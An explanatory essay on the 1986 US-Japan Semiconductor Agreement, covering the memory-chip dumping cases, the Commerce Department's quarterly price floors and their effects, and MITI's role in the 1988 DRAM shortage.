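# The 1986 US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement: What It Achieved and What It Suggests for Managing AI Rivalry

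## How the United States and Japan came to sign the 1986 agreement

The United States and Japan signed the Semiconductor Agreement, a five-year trade arrangement, on 2 September 1986. Japan promised to stop its chipmakers from selling memory chips below "fair value", to monitor their costs and prices, and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. Governments have seldom tried to manage a rivalry over an advanced technology by written agreement. Those that now want to do so with artificial intelligence (AI) can look at which of the 1986 promises held and who made money from them.

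### Memory chips and the firms that made them

The dispute was over two kinds of memory chip, a small part of the chip business. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on, and erasable programmable read-only memory (EPROM) chips keep a stored program without power. DRAMs made up 7 percent of US semiconductor purchases in 1985 and EPROMs another 3 percent, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) by the economist Douglas Irwin. Irwin worked in 1986 and 1987 for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, one of the agencies most sceptical of the industry's case.

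DRAMs from different firms do the same job, so buyers choose on price. The chips come in generations, each with four times the capacity of the last: 1K (1,024 bits) in 1970, then 4K, 16K, 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982 and 1M in 1985. Buyers move to a new generation once its price falls to about five times that of the old one. Computer makers will pay more than four times as much because mounting fewer chips saves board space and assembly work, as the US International Trade Commission (USITC) explained in *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1986). A firm that is late with the new generation can lose its sales within months.

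A chip maker has to design the chip and equip a plant before it sells anything, and then has only a few years to earn the money back. The materials and labour in one more chip cost very little. Unit costs also fall as a maker's total output grows and fewer of its chips come out defective, an effect known as the learning curve. So the firm that produces the most tends to end up with the lowest costs, and the market has room for only a few firms. When demand drops, hardly any makers cut production, because selling chips even at a low price brings in some cash, and making them adds experience. Prices fall instead. In the recession of 1985, the industry's output kept growing rapidly while prices collapsed.

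American merchant producers, such as Intel, Motorola, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), National Semiconductor and the small Idaho firm Micron, made chips to sell to others, while captive producers, such as IBM and AT&T, made chips for their own machines. IBM was the world's largest semiconductor producer in the mid-1980s but still had to buy many chips from other firms. Higher chip prices help merchants but generally hurt captive producers. Texas Instruments was also a merchant, but it had factories in Japan and did not want to put them at risk.

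Merchant firms, which sold their chips to other companies, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977 to lobby Washington. In 1982 they admitted captive producers such as IBM, which made chips for their own use, to give the SIA more influence. But the merchants then needed IBM's agreement on trade policy, and the SIA never filed a dumping complaint of its own.

Meanwhile, Japanese firms had taken over the DRAM market. The US share of world sales fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). Much of this shift happened during recoveries. US firms had held back on building new plants after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese newcomers filled the gap, taking 40 percent of the 16K market by 1979. The same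 thing happened in the next recession, and by the end of 1981 Japanese firms had 70 percent of the 64K market.

Japanese chipmakers were mostly divisions of large electronics groups backed by banks. They invested about 28 percent of sales in plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 percent for US firms. Their chips also had fewer defects, as the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported in 1981, infuriating its American suppliers. How much the Japanese government helped them is disputed. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) estimated government help at between $507 million and $2 billion for 1976–82. Irwin counts a $200 million joint research programme and calls the government's role "modest".

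### The slump of 1985

US shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, and memory makers built capacity for continued growth. In 1985 shipments fell by 8 percent. A 64K DRAM that sold for about $3.00 in early 1984 sold for $0.75 by the middle of 1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. The DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent. Merchant firms earned over 14 percent on sales before tax in 1984 and lost almost 10 percent in 1985. Mostek went bankrupt. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, which left Texas Instruments and Micron as the only US merchant firms making them.

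It is hard to blame the slump itself on Japan. Three-quarters of the fall in US chipmakers' revenue came from weaker demand and a quarter from lost market share, according to a government working group whose figures Irwin cites. Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs. The slide in 64K chip prices began when Micron, an American firm, announced a sharp cut in October 1984 and others followed, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993).

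### Four legal cases

Between June and December 1985, US firms and officials opened four cases against Japan. Three alleged dumping, which in US law means selling an import below its home-market price or an officially calculated cost. The Commerce Department decides whether dumping took place and by how much, and the USITC decides whether it injured a US industry. If both find against the exporter, importers pay a duty to cover the difference. The fourth case fell under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it judges unfair.

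| Case | Who brought it, and when | Dumping margins | Position after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Japan's chip market (Section 301) | SIA, 14 June 1985 | None | Suspended |
| 64K DRAMs | Micron, 24 June 1985 | 11.87 to 35.34 percent (final) | Duties in force |
| EPROMs | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor, 30 September 1985 | 21.7 to 188.0 percent (preliminary) | Suspended |
| 256K and larger DRAMs | Commerce Department, December 1985 | 19.8 to 108.72 percent (preliminary) | Suspended |

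The SIA based its petition on market shares. In 1984 US firms made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe, 47 percent in other markets and 11 percent in Japan. Japan had abolished its formal import quotas in 1975, yet the US share there had hardly changed in a decade. The SIA blamed "buy Japan" attitudes and quiet government encouragement.

Economists in the administration were not convinced by the SIA's petition. The SIA could name no current government measure that kept chips out, and Japan's biggest chip buyers were also its biggest chipmakers, much like IBM. Foreign suppliers already had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market by the SIA's own numbers, excluding the chips that Japanese firms made for themselves. But the SIA was asking the government to open Japan's market rather than close the American one, which suited the administration because it wanted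 to head off a protectionist trade bill in Congress.

Ten days later, Micron, which was not an SIA member, filed a dumping complaint. The EPROM makers filed theirs in September, after the discovery of a memo in which Hitachi told distributors to undercut any rival's quote by 10 percent and guaranteed them a 25 percent profit margin. The memo named Intel, AMD and Fujitsu as targets, though Flamm notes that most accounts leave out Fujitsu.

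The Commerce Department started the December case without a request from any company, which it had never done before in a dumping case. Clyde Prestowitz, a department official who championed the industry, proposed it as "shock treatment" to gain leverage in negotiations. The case covered 256K chips and every later generation, including chips not yet on sale. When the USITC gave its preliminary ruling in *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of 256 Kilobits and Above from Japan* (1986), two commissioners would extend the case only as far as 1M chips.

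The dumping margins are less damning than they look because of how the department calculated them. The petitioners argued that Japanese home prices were themselves below cost, so officials calculated a fair price from costs instead. The cost rules that the two governments later attached to the agreement follow the same method. They start with the cost of manufacture, add at least 10 percent for general expenses such as research and administration, and then add 8 percent of the total as profit. With the 10 percent minimum, a chip that costs $1.00 to make has a fair value of about $1.19. A firm that sells it for $1.10 exactly covers its costs but is dumping by 8 percent, and one that sells it for $0.90 is dumping by about 32 percent.

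In the 64K case, the Commerce Department assumed an even higher profit rate. Only one Japanese firm supplied profit figures that officials could verify. It had earned more than 8 percent in the first half of 1985, so the department assumed the same rate for the others. Irwin concludes that it is "by no means evident" that the Japanese were selling at a loss.

Even real losses would not prove much about whether a firm was trying to ruin its rivals. Flamm modelled a chip's whole life with learning effects and limited capacity and found that prices fall below average cost for part of that time even when no firm has that aim. Firms accept early losses because each chip they make lowers the cost of the next, and a law that compares price with cost each quarter will treat those early sales as violations.

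American chipmakers gave a different explanation. Robert Noyce of Intel had argued since 1979 that the Japanese were selling cheaply to drive rivals out and would recoup their losses later, as the oil states had done once the West depended on them. The industry thought it had seen this happen in March 1982, when the price of Japanese 64K chips in the United States suddenly doubled. By Flamm's account, the price rose because American complaints about dumping had led Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to press Japanese firms to cut exports. A few months later the US Justice Department was investigating the same firms for fixing prices too high. Noyce's theory assumes that Japanese firms acted together, but according to the Hitachi memo they were undercutting one another in 1985.

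The USITC ruled four to two for Micron. The majority stressed the industry's poor finances and its need for steady profits to pay for the next generation of chips. Anne Brunsdale, dissenting, noted that Japanese 64K chips had fallen from 29.3 percent of US DRAM consumption in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985, measured in bits, and that the industry had had a similar slump ten years earlier. Her import figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because chips trade on a world market and a glut in Japan lowers US prices even if the chips are not exported there. The Federal Trade Commission (1986), which enforces competition law, also told the USITC that a predatory strategy in DRAMs was unlikely.

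The ruling brought duties of up to 35 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Imposes Stiff Penalties on Some Imported Chips*. Most American firms no longer made the chip subject to these duties.

### Why almost nobody wanted the duties

After the ruling on 64K DRAMs, everyone expected the same result for EPROMs and larger DRAMs. Importers were already posting bonds to cover the preliminary dumping margins. But Micron was almost the only party that stood to gain if the cases went to final rulings.

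Computer makers and captive producers feared that the United States would become what Irwin calls a "high-priced island", where they paid more for memory than their competitors abroad. Merchant chipmakers worried that, because duties apply only at the US border, Japanese firms could keep selling cheaply in Europe and Asia and take the Americans' customers there. US chipmakers also did much of their assembly overseas and shipped the chips home, and in 1985 they had persuaded both governments to abolish most chip tariffs.

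Japanese firms had reason to prefer a deal to duties, because the US Treasury collects the extra money when a duty raises the price of a chip, while exporters keep it if they raise the price by the same amount by limiting supply. This is why exporting countries often agree to a voluntary export restraint, a limit that they impose on themselves under pressure from the importer. Japanese firms had begun to cut exports before there was an agreement. In July 1985 a leading politician of the ruling party urged chipmakers to hold back exports, and within a week Hitachi announced a cut of 30 percent and Toshiba one of 20 percent. By December prices of 64K chips were recovering. Flamm judges that the recovery came too late, because by then only a formal agreement between governments could halt the dumping cases.

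MITI wanted all the cases closed without firm promises about sales in Japan or prices in third-country markets (those outside the United States and Japan). Early in 1986 it offered a price floor on exports to the United States alone, which the Americans refused. MITI also offered to have Japan's five largest chip users buy 20 percent of their chips from US suppliers by 1990. The SIA turned this down because it would have raised the US share of the whole Japanese market only to about 13 percent. The SIA's own studies suggested that its members would win 24 to 40 percent in a free market, and it wanted a number in writing.

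The US Trade Representative, whose office led the talks, essentially wanted whatever would satisfy the SIA, whose people often sat in the next room. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the talks failed. In June a US negotiator told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. The final EPROM ruling was due on 30 July, and the two sides settled shortly before midnight that day. President Ronald Reagan called the result "an historic agreement" (Reagan Library, 1986).

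### What the two governments signed

The text itself, GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), is short, and its wording is firm in some places and remarkably soft in others. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, set the rules of world trade at the time, and Washington had to notify its members of the deal.)

On prices, the Commerce Department suspended the EPROM and 256K dumping cases in return for separate undertakings from the Japanese companies. Each company would report its costs and sales, and every quarter the department would set a minimum US price for that company, called the foreign market value (FMV). The Japanese government promised to take "appropriate actions" under its own laws to prevent exports to the United States below a company's fair value. The US government kept the right to start new dumping cases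 at any time.

Monitoring extended beyond DRAMs and EPROMs. Japanese exporters also had to send MITI cost and price data for other products, including static memory chips, microprocessors and custom chips. If the United States suspected sales below fair value, it could present its evidence and request immediate consultations, limited to 14 days. For third-country markets, Japan agreed only to monitor costs and export prices "as appropriate", and it did not promise to act on what it found. The Americans believed that Japan had committed to stop dumping in all markets, but MITI later denied this.

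The agreement's language is softest on market access. Japan would "impress upon" its chip users the need to buy foreign chips, set up an organisation to help foreign firms sell in Japan, and encourage long-term relationships and joint product development. Improvement should be "gradual and steady". The published text gives no figure, and the 20 percent share that the SIA had wanted went into a secret side letter.

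The agreement was to run until 31 July 1991. Either government could end it with sixty days' notice if emergency talks broke down, but the main pressure on Japan came from a separate US document. In *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, Reagan (1986) suspended the SIA's case only for as long as Japan met its commitments and declared in advance that any failure would be grounds for action. Sanctions followed within eight months. Nobody had settled how MITI would make private companies charge more or buy American. Irwin writes that US negotiators mistakenly did not see this as a major concern.

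### Four yardsticks

The parties wanted different things, so there are several ways to judge what they got. One is whether dumping stopped in the United States and in third countries. "Dumping" here meant selling below a price set by an official formula, not necessarily below cost. Another is whether Japan's market opened, which both sides could measure from the 8.5 percent share that foreign firms held in the second quarter of 1986.

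A third question is whether American firms stayed in memory chips. The agreement contains no commitment on this, but the fear that they would leave was behind the petitions and much of the support in Congress. Most of the damage was done by the time the agreement was signed. *Japan Firms Cited for Dumping Chips*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that analysts were already saying the first 64K ruling had come too late to do much good for US makers. EPROM producers could still hope for some relief.

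The last factor was the alliance. The State Department and the National Security Council had long opposed labeling Japan an unfair trader, and part of the Pentagon was happy to buy cheap chips from a country it regarded as a key strategic ally. When the two governments signed the agreement in September 1986, the United States had not imposed retaliatory tariffs on Japan since World War II.

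## How the price floors were set, and when they raised prices

Japan's firmest promise in 1986 was to keep its companies from selling memory chips in the United States below fair value. The Commerce Department defined fair value by issuing price floors (FMVs) every quarter until mid-1991, which it calculated from each company's costs. Accurate floors were hard to set because memory chips got cheaper to make month after month, and the department's cost figures were always several months old.

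### From a cost report to a price floor

Every quarter, each company sent the department a report giving the actual cost of making each chip in the previous quarter and a projection, based on that figure, of the cost in the current quarter. The department reviewed the report and used the projected cost as the floor for the next quarter. In Flamm's notation, the floor for quarter t is the projected cost for t−1, which is based on the actual cost in t−2.

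Suppose a chip costs $4.00 to make in the first quarter and the cost falls by 15 percent a quarter, to $3.40 in the second and $2.89 in the third. The floor for the third quarter is based on a report the company files in the second, which contains the actual first-quarter cost and a projection for the second quarter. If the company projects its cost correctly and the department accepts the projection, the floor before profit is $3.40. If the projection assumes no progress, it is $4.00. These floors are 18 to 38 percent above the actual third-quarter cost. Adding the 8 percent profit in the department's formula puts them 27 to 49 percent above cost.

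A 15 percent quarterly fall in unit cost is plausible for a young chip. Flamm cites the industry's usual rule of thumb that unit cost drops by 28 percent each time a maker doubles its total output to date. At that rate, a 15 percent fall requires total output to grow by about 40 percent in the quarter, which is easy when production has only just begun. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured slower learning, about 20 percent per doubling on average over seven generations of DRAM, which would require output to grow by about two-thirds. The delay hardly matters for an old chip. If costs are falling by 3 percent a quarter, the same procedure gives a floor only 3 to 6 percent too high, so the floors affected the newest chips most.

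The accounting of research costs could push the same way. Trade law generally charges research and development (R&D) against revenue when a company spends the money, but spreads the cost of a factory over its years of use. *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (Flamm 1993) reports the complaint that this makes new high-technology imports artificially expensive. Defenders reply that companies often divide their R&D costs among products by sales, which assigns part of the cost of new chips to old ones. This does not help a newcomer, which has no old chips to share the cost.

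The department gave each company its own floor so that low-cost producers could still cut prices, according to Irwin. In a market where buyers choose on price, a company with a higher floor than its rivals could therefore lose all its American sales, no matter how low a price it was willing to accept.

The floors were secret, so any comparison with market prices has to rely on estimates. The companies had to file public versions of their cost reports, with every figure altered by up to 20 percent in either direction. Flamm estimated the average floor by averaging these figures across companies, assuming the alterations would cancel out. The SIA, the chipmakers' lobby, made its own estimates from the companies' actual costs, and the two sets are close.

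For the first few quarters, the department also changed the companies' cost figures before using them, and its numbers differed widely from theirs. By the second half of 1987 the two sides had procedures both accepted, and the floors settled near the companies' own projections.

### Why chipmakers sell below cost

Most of the chips from a new production line are defective. According to Kaufman's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, the share of good chips can be as low as 5 percent at the start and as high as 90 percent once engineers have refined the process. The same silicon and machine time can therefore yield up to eighteen times as many chips to sell. A chipmaker that expects this improvement has a reason to sell its early output below cost, because producing in volume brings the cost down. The industry calls this forward pricing.

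American firms were selling chips below cost long before anyone accused the Japanese of dumping. In 1963 Fairchild, a pioneer of the US chip industry, had a military chip that also suited television sets. It cost $100 to make and sold for $150. A vacuum tube that did the same job cost $1.05, so Fairchild sold the chip to the television maker Zenith for $1.05. Within two years Fairchild had cut the price to 50 cents and was making a profit.

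Besides learning, a slump can be a legitimate reason to sell below cost, because chipmakers keep producing as long as the price covers their running costs. The department's cost formula didn't allow for this. In the 64K case, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the department counted both depreciation and past R&D as production costs.

Flamm's model of a chip's life, which follows the 1M DRAM, shows how often honest pricing would look like dumping. Each firm in it decides how big a plant to build before the chip goes on sale, and then how hard to run the plant over a life of five years. It takes its rivals' plans as given, so nobody is trying to drive anybody out. For a plant with room to spare, the most profitable output is the one at which

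marginal revenue = d + c/w − v

Here d is the cost of assembling and testing one chip, which Flamm put at about $1.02 including overheads. Processing one wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once, costs c, about $530, and w is the number of good chips on the wafer. The wafer cost per chip is $10.60 with 50 good chips and $2.65 with 200. The last term, v, is the amount that making one more chip today will save on the cost of all future chips. It is large when a chip is new and zero at the end of its life. Because of v, a firm may sell for less than its current marginal cost, d + c/w, without trying to harm its rivals.

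If firms could expand as they liked, this rule would keep marginal revenue constant for the chip's whole life, as the economist Michael Spence showed in 1981. With steady demand, the price would stay constant too, but real chip prices fall steeply. In Flamm's model, firms can't make more than their plants allow, and in the most realistic version they run the plants at full capacity for all five years. As the share of good chips rises, the plants produce more of them each month, and the price falls until buyers take them all.

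With plausible numbers for costs, demand and learning, the price in this model is below marginal cost for the first 3 percent of the chip's life, or about two months, and below average cost for roughly the first third, or 20 months. The simulation leaves out the 8 percent profit that the department included in "fair value". Adding it would lengthen the time a firm's price was below fair value.

Part of the argument doesn't need a simulation. If firms keep entering a business until they can earn only a normal return, the average price over a chip's life equals its average cost. A firm that sells above average cost in some months must therefore sell below it in others. Every firm will eventually violate a rule that requires price to cover average cost each quarter.

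The evidence for the model's detailed results is mixed. The model gives an industry of nine to fourteen firms, depending on the cost of R&D, and actual DRAM generations at peak production have been about as concentrated as an industry of ten equal-sized firms. It also tracks the actual price of 1M chips reasonably well, but those prices date from 1988 to 1991, when the agreement was itself affecting the market, and the model leaves out booms and slumps in demand. The timing of below-cost sales depends on assumptions about yields. When Flamm assumed very high yields from the start, these sales moved to the second half of the chip's life, so exempting new chips would not be enough to make an average-cost test safe.

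Flamm preferred a test based on marginal cost, with an allowance for the first months of a new chip. In the simulations, this test gives false alarms only at the very start. Hart, in *Flawed policy*, a review of Flamm's later book on the dispute, objects that officials would struggle to find the data it requires, since even Flamm had great trouble finding them.

A simpler option was to look at the prices Japanese customers were paying. The FTC's analysts concluded that the Japanese market for 256K and larger DRAMs was competitive, and FTC staff advised the Commerce Department to use prices there instead of constructed costs. That would have removed most of the case for dumping. In the 64K case, the American firm Micron had acknowledged in its petition that US prices might be slightly higher than Japanese ones.

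### Who a floor helps

A price floor that doesn't account for costs falling as producers gain experience can help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the agreement's floor harmed US industrial interests more than Japanese ones. It guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. Because it didn't apply inside Japan, Japanese computer and electronics firms could also buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

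An earlier paper, Baldwin's *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, describes how a price floor would force chipmakers to cut capacity, raising world prices and turning the market into a cartel. This follows from the learning curve, since chipmakers' costs fall as they produce more. A company that can't sell its early output cheaply sells less of it, so a large plant is no longer profitable. With less output, the company also learns more slowly and its costs stay higher. That keeps the next quarter's floor higher too, because the Commerce Department calculates it from those costs.

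This is a strong argument about a floor that holds prices up. Whether the actual floors did so depends on the year.

### When the floors raised prices

The department issued the first floors in August 1986, before the two governments had signed the agreement. It worked from old production data, and by late September the US price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Computer makers were shocked. They had assumed, perhaps naively, that the high dumping margins announced during the talks were a bargaining tool and would never be applied. The American Electronics Association warned that its members might have to move production of computers and other goods abroad. Another trade group, for makers of computers and business equipment, asked the commerce secretary to change the method.

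The SIA then brought the department better data. The next quarter's floors were lower, and prices came down.

The floors are the most likely cause of this episode, since prices jumped when the floors took effect and fell when the department lowered them. The delay in the cost data explains only part of the increase. The preliminary ruling had put the fair value of Japanese 256K and 1M chips an average of about 40 percent above their US price, so even floors based on current costs would have caused a steep rise, and the delay added to it.

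After that, the floors mattered much less than either side implied. Flamm compared his estimates with the contract prices that large American customers paid.

| Period | 256K DRAMs | 1M DRAMs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1987 to late 1989 | US price well above the floor | US price above the average floor, and mostly above the highest company's floor |
| 1990 to mid-1991 | US price below the floor; Japanese output fell sharply | US price close to the average floor; moderate cuts in Japanese output |

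For about two years, then, the floors didn't keep American prices up, because companies could sell their chips for far more than the minimum. Yet chip buyers complained most in this period, because DRAM prices were soaring. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, notes that memory had been getting cheaper for twenty years before the first substantial and sustained price increases on record, in 1987 and 1988. The shortage came from demand and from the production cuts that the Japanese government had urged on its companies.

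The floors began to matter again in 1990, when demand weakened. The US price of 256K chips fell below the floor, leaving at least some Japanese suppliers too expensive for the American market. Few supporters of the floors can have wanted this. Firms from other countries, which had no price floors, had already made almost two-fifths of the world's 256K chips in 1989. For 1M chips, moderate cuts in Japanese production were enough to keep the price near the floor.

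Companies also had legal ways around the floors. In August 1986 Motorola agreed to buy unfinished chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States, which avoided the FMVs. Japanese firms opened chip plants in the United States for the same reason. The protection did not lead any American company that had given up DRAMs to resume making them on its own.

The record supports part of Baldwin's argument. In autumn 1986 the floors raised costs for American computer makers, and a gap later opened between prices in Japan and abroad, as Baldwin's account predicts. But the floors can't have directly guaranteed the high profits of 1988, when prices were well above them. If the floors contributed to those profits, they did so indirectly, by discouraging investment in 1987 or by helping companies coordinate.

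Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, used the behaviour of non-Japanese firms to estimate the cost of making a 1M chip, and then calculated the Japanese firms' margins. These were far higher than competition along a learning curve would produce, and Park concludes that the agreement made it easier for the firms to collude. Park also finds that the price did not rise above the Japanese firms' average marginal cost, which is hard to reconcile with Flamm's finding that American buyers paid more than the full cost plus profit. Flamm's figures seem more reliable on the level of costs, because they come from the companies' own reports, while Park's come from a model of how firms ought to behave. Both studies suggest that competition was weaker than it should have been.

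### The case for the floors

The best argument for a price floor is that a country has few other ways to deal with predatory pricing from abroad. If a domestic firm sells at a loss to ruin its rivals, the competition authorities can take it to court. They have much less power over what a foreign company does in its own country, but the government can control the price at which the company's goods enter. Flamm thought the average-cost test indefensible, but he accepts that a border measure could make sense as a second-best substitute for competition law. He also cites the economist Paul Milgrom's argument that governments should be especially alert to predatory pricing in growing, technologically advanced industries, where scaring off competitors is most profitable.

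In 1988 David Yoffie of Harvard Business School, who joined Intel's board the following year, sharpened an old argument of Robert Noyce's. Yoffie granted that cheap imports normally benefit consumers, but in an industry that is expensive to re-enter, foreign firms can charge what they like once the domestic ones are gone. On this view, the 1988 shortage resulted from letting American DRAM makers be driven out of the market, and a price floor in 1983 or 1984 would have been an inexpensive way to guard against it.

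The weak point in this argument is that Japanese firms may not have been engaged in predation. Tech Monitor, a technology news service, put American memory makers' losses in 1985–86 at $2 billion and their Japanese competitors' at a reported $4 billion. Losses on that scale are as consistent with a glut as with a plan to outlast the Americans, and the FTC's analysts thought Japanese firms were probably not pricing to drive competitors out of business. Even if Yoffie was right about the danger, the floors came after most American firms had stopped making DRAMs, so they mainly protected the companies that had won the market.

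EPROMs make a better test because American firms were still making them. The department set floors for EPROMs by the same method as for DRAMs, but EPROM buyers saw nothing like the DRAM price surge of 1988. Irwin argues that because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor had never left the EPROM market, Japanese companies had a much smaller share of it and much less power to raise prices. Defenders of the agreement can fairly cite this as evidence for Yoffie's point that domestic producers keep foreign ones from overcharging. It also means that the floors alone didn't cause the DRAM surge, though this is only one comparison, and the boom in computers, which use a lot of DRAM, may explain some of the difference.

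The floors may well have helped keep the American EPROM makers alive. Intel and its allies were clearly getting better prices than they would have without government action. In March 1986, after the preliminary dumping ruling on EPROMs, Intel reportedly raised its EPROM prices an average of 25 percent. Japanese producers raised their prices at home and held back from low-priced sales. Flamm's worldwide price index for EPROMs also departs from its earlier pattern in these years, though without a spike like the one in DRAM prices.

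But Intel's price rise came five months before the first floor. The threat of duties caused it, and duties might have had much the same effect on American prices without the agreement. The floors could add more in other countries, where US duties had no effect, but Japanese companies' compliance there was patchy at first.

The timing also suggests that the price floors didn't rescue American EPROM makers. By October 1985 Intel and National Semiconductor had announced that they were giving up DRAMs, but they kept making EPROMs through the worst of the slump, before they had any protection. Texas Instruments, the largest American EPROM maker, hadn't joined the dumping complaint, although its factories in Japan gave it another reason to stay out. The floors probably made a viable business more profitable, and nobody has shown that it would have closed without them.

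In October 1990 the SIA and a new lobby of computer makers, the Computer Systems Policy Project, jointly declared the antidumping provisions a "success" and asked the Commerce Department to stop issuing price floors. The praise was part of a compromise between the computer makers, who wanted the floors gone, and the SIA, which wanted their support for a new agreement. The 1991 agreement dropped the floors. Japanese companies still had to collect the same cost data, so that the department could open a fast dumping investigation if prices fell again, and Flamm thought this threat would continue to influence what they charged.

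## The 1988 memory shortage and who gained from it

American buyers paid far more than the price floors for DRAMs in 1988, so the floors can't have directly caused that year's shortage. Cuts in Japanese output are a likelier cause. Japan made these cuts because MITI had promised to stop Japanese companies from exporting chips to the United States below fair value, and the Americans expected the same in every other market. The ministry couldn't tell private companies what to charge, so its best option was to press them to make fewer chips, which would raise prices.

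### How a price promise became a supply cut

Under an ordinary voluntary export restraint (VER), officials set a quantity, such as a number of cars per year, and divide it among the exporters. MITI instead had to start from a price. It had to guess how many chips the world would buy at fair value, which differed by company and changed every quarter, and then get the companies to make no more than that. Irwin calls this an "antidumping VER" and thinks it is harder to run than the usual kind.

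MITI began by publishing forecasts of supply and demand, which companies were meant to treat as production targets. It had no legal power to punish companies that ignored them, but exporters needed licences, and a company that kept its output up could face long delays in getting them. Many firms evaded the guidance at first. One of the least cooperative was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company that stood to gain from higher prices.

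In February 1987 MITI urged producers to cut output by 10 percent. Japanese chipmakers had just been through a ruinous slump, and the ministry wanted the cut for its own reasons, as a step towards an anti-recession cartel in which companies would coordinate production and investment. The chipmakers complied after April, when the United States put tariffs on other Japanese goods.

According to Flamm, the guidance also covered investment in new plants. MITI publicly gave up production controls in November 1987, after foreign governments objected, but its guidance on investment reportedly continued into 1988. The investment guidance may have mattered more than the output cut, because a company can restart an idle production line faster than it can build a new plant.

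By late 1987, according to Flamm's study of DRAM prices, MITI also had informal guidelines on how many chips should go to each export region, so that companies would not supply one region at the expense of another. It also made exporting harder for brokers, who might otherwise have bought chips cheaply in Japan and sold them abroad. Prices inside Japan, which MITI didn't regulate, soon fell below export prices.

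American chipmakers disagreed about whether to welcome the cuts. Micron thought that 10 percent was too small. The SIA attacked the cuts, and its president, Andrew Procassini, accused MITI of creating shortages when the agreement required only that companies charge at least their costs. Irwin finds the complaint "baffling", since buyers of a standard product won't pay more for the same number of chips. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce Department official behind the 256K dumping case, later conceded the point, writing that Washington had in effect asked for a cartel when it asked Tokyo to make its companies charge more.

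### The same thing had happened in 1982

MITI had dealt with American complaints this way before. In 1960, when US firms wanted protection from cheap Japanese transistors, the ministry set quotas and minimum prices for transistor radios sold to the United States.

The doubling of US prices for 64K DRAMs in March 1982 followed the same pattern, according to Flamm's reconstruction from the trade press. In February MITI had told chipmakers to avoid exports that might bring dumping charges, and Japanese suppliers began to ration their American customers. In early April producers in Tokyo confirmed to reporters that they were cutting exports to ease trade friction, and US Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige welcomed the news. The next day MITI and the companies denied any restraints.

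When the Justice Department began its price-fixing inquiry that July, an NEC spokesman, apparently unaware of the legal danger, said Japanese companies had set US prices fairly high to avoid suspicion of dumping. Another company's spokesman asked, "cartel or dumping, which is it?" US prices stayed above Japanese prices until early 1983. Demand then recovered, Japanese prices caught up, and the investigation faded away.

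A few months earlier, Japanese firms had tried to hold back supply without the ministry and failed. In September 1981, as the price of the new 64K chip plunged, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each announced that they would stop increasing output. Before the end of the year Oki and Mitsubishi announced increases, and the restraint collapsed. Once MITI stepped in, the firms managed to hold back supply within weeks. This is only one comparison, but it bears directly on who was responsible for the 1988 shortage.

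In 1982 Japanese firms made about two-thirds of the world's 64K DRAMs. By 1986, when the agreement came into force, they made 82 percent of 256K chips and 99 percent of 1M chips, so the same kind of restraint was now likely to have a larger effect.

### The shortage

DRAM prices normally fall steeply after a chip goes on sale. But the price of the 256K chip rose almost 60 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to about $3.50 at the end of 1988. The shortage was worst early in 1988, when spot prices roughly quadrupled within a few months.

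Spot prices are what buyers pay brokers and distributors for immediate delivery. American customers bought 70 to 80 percent of their chips directly from the makers under contracts agreed months in advance, and contract prices rose much less than spot prices. The shortage was therefore worst for small firms without contracts and for computer makers that had underestimated their sales.

Buyers faced high prices, and some could not get enough chips at all. American companies complained that Japanese suppliers were withholding chips, and some hinted that this was revenge for the trade dispute. Irwin thinks it more likely that the suppliers were favoring long-standing customers. The political scientist Daniel Okimoto had written in 1987, before the shortage, that Japanese firms served loyal customers first and occasional buyers last when chips were scarce.

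Japanese electronics companies did better. Long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while American prices rose sharply, and the gap lasted into 1989. Spot prices in the two countries were roughly equal, according to the available data, evidently because brokers could still move some chips across the Pacific. But they couldn't do this for the much larger volume sold under contract.

### Why prices rose

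Part of the shortage can be explained without deliberate limits on supply. Computer sales recovered strongly in 1987 and 1988, and by the end of 1987 chip plants were running close to full capacity. Producers may have underestimated the recovery, and the share of good chips on each wafer was improving more slowly than they had expected. Richard Gilbert, an economist who commented on Flamm's paper at a Brookings Institution meeting in December 1992, saw no evidence of a cartel. He blamed a boom in personal computers that happened to coincide with the export limits.

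Demand surely started the price rise, but it doesn't explain why the industry had so little spare capacity. Semiconductor firms usually build ahead of a recovery, and in 1987 the Japanese government was discouraging them from doing so. But the firms had just lost a great deal of money and might have built cautiously anyway. We lack an estimate of how much capacity they would have added without MITI's guidance. Irwin gives both causes and puts demand first, which seems about right for 1988.

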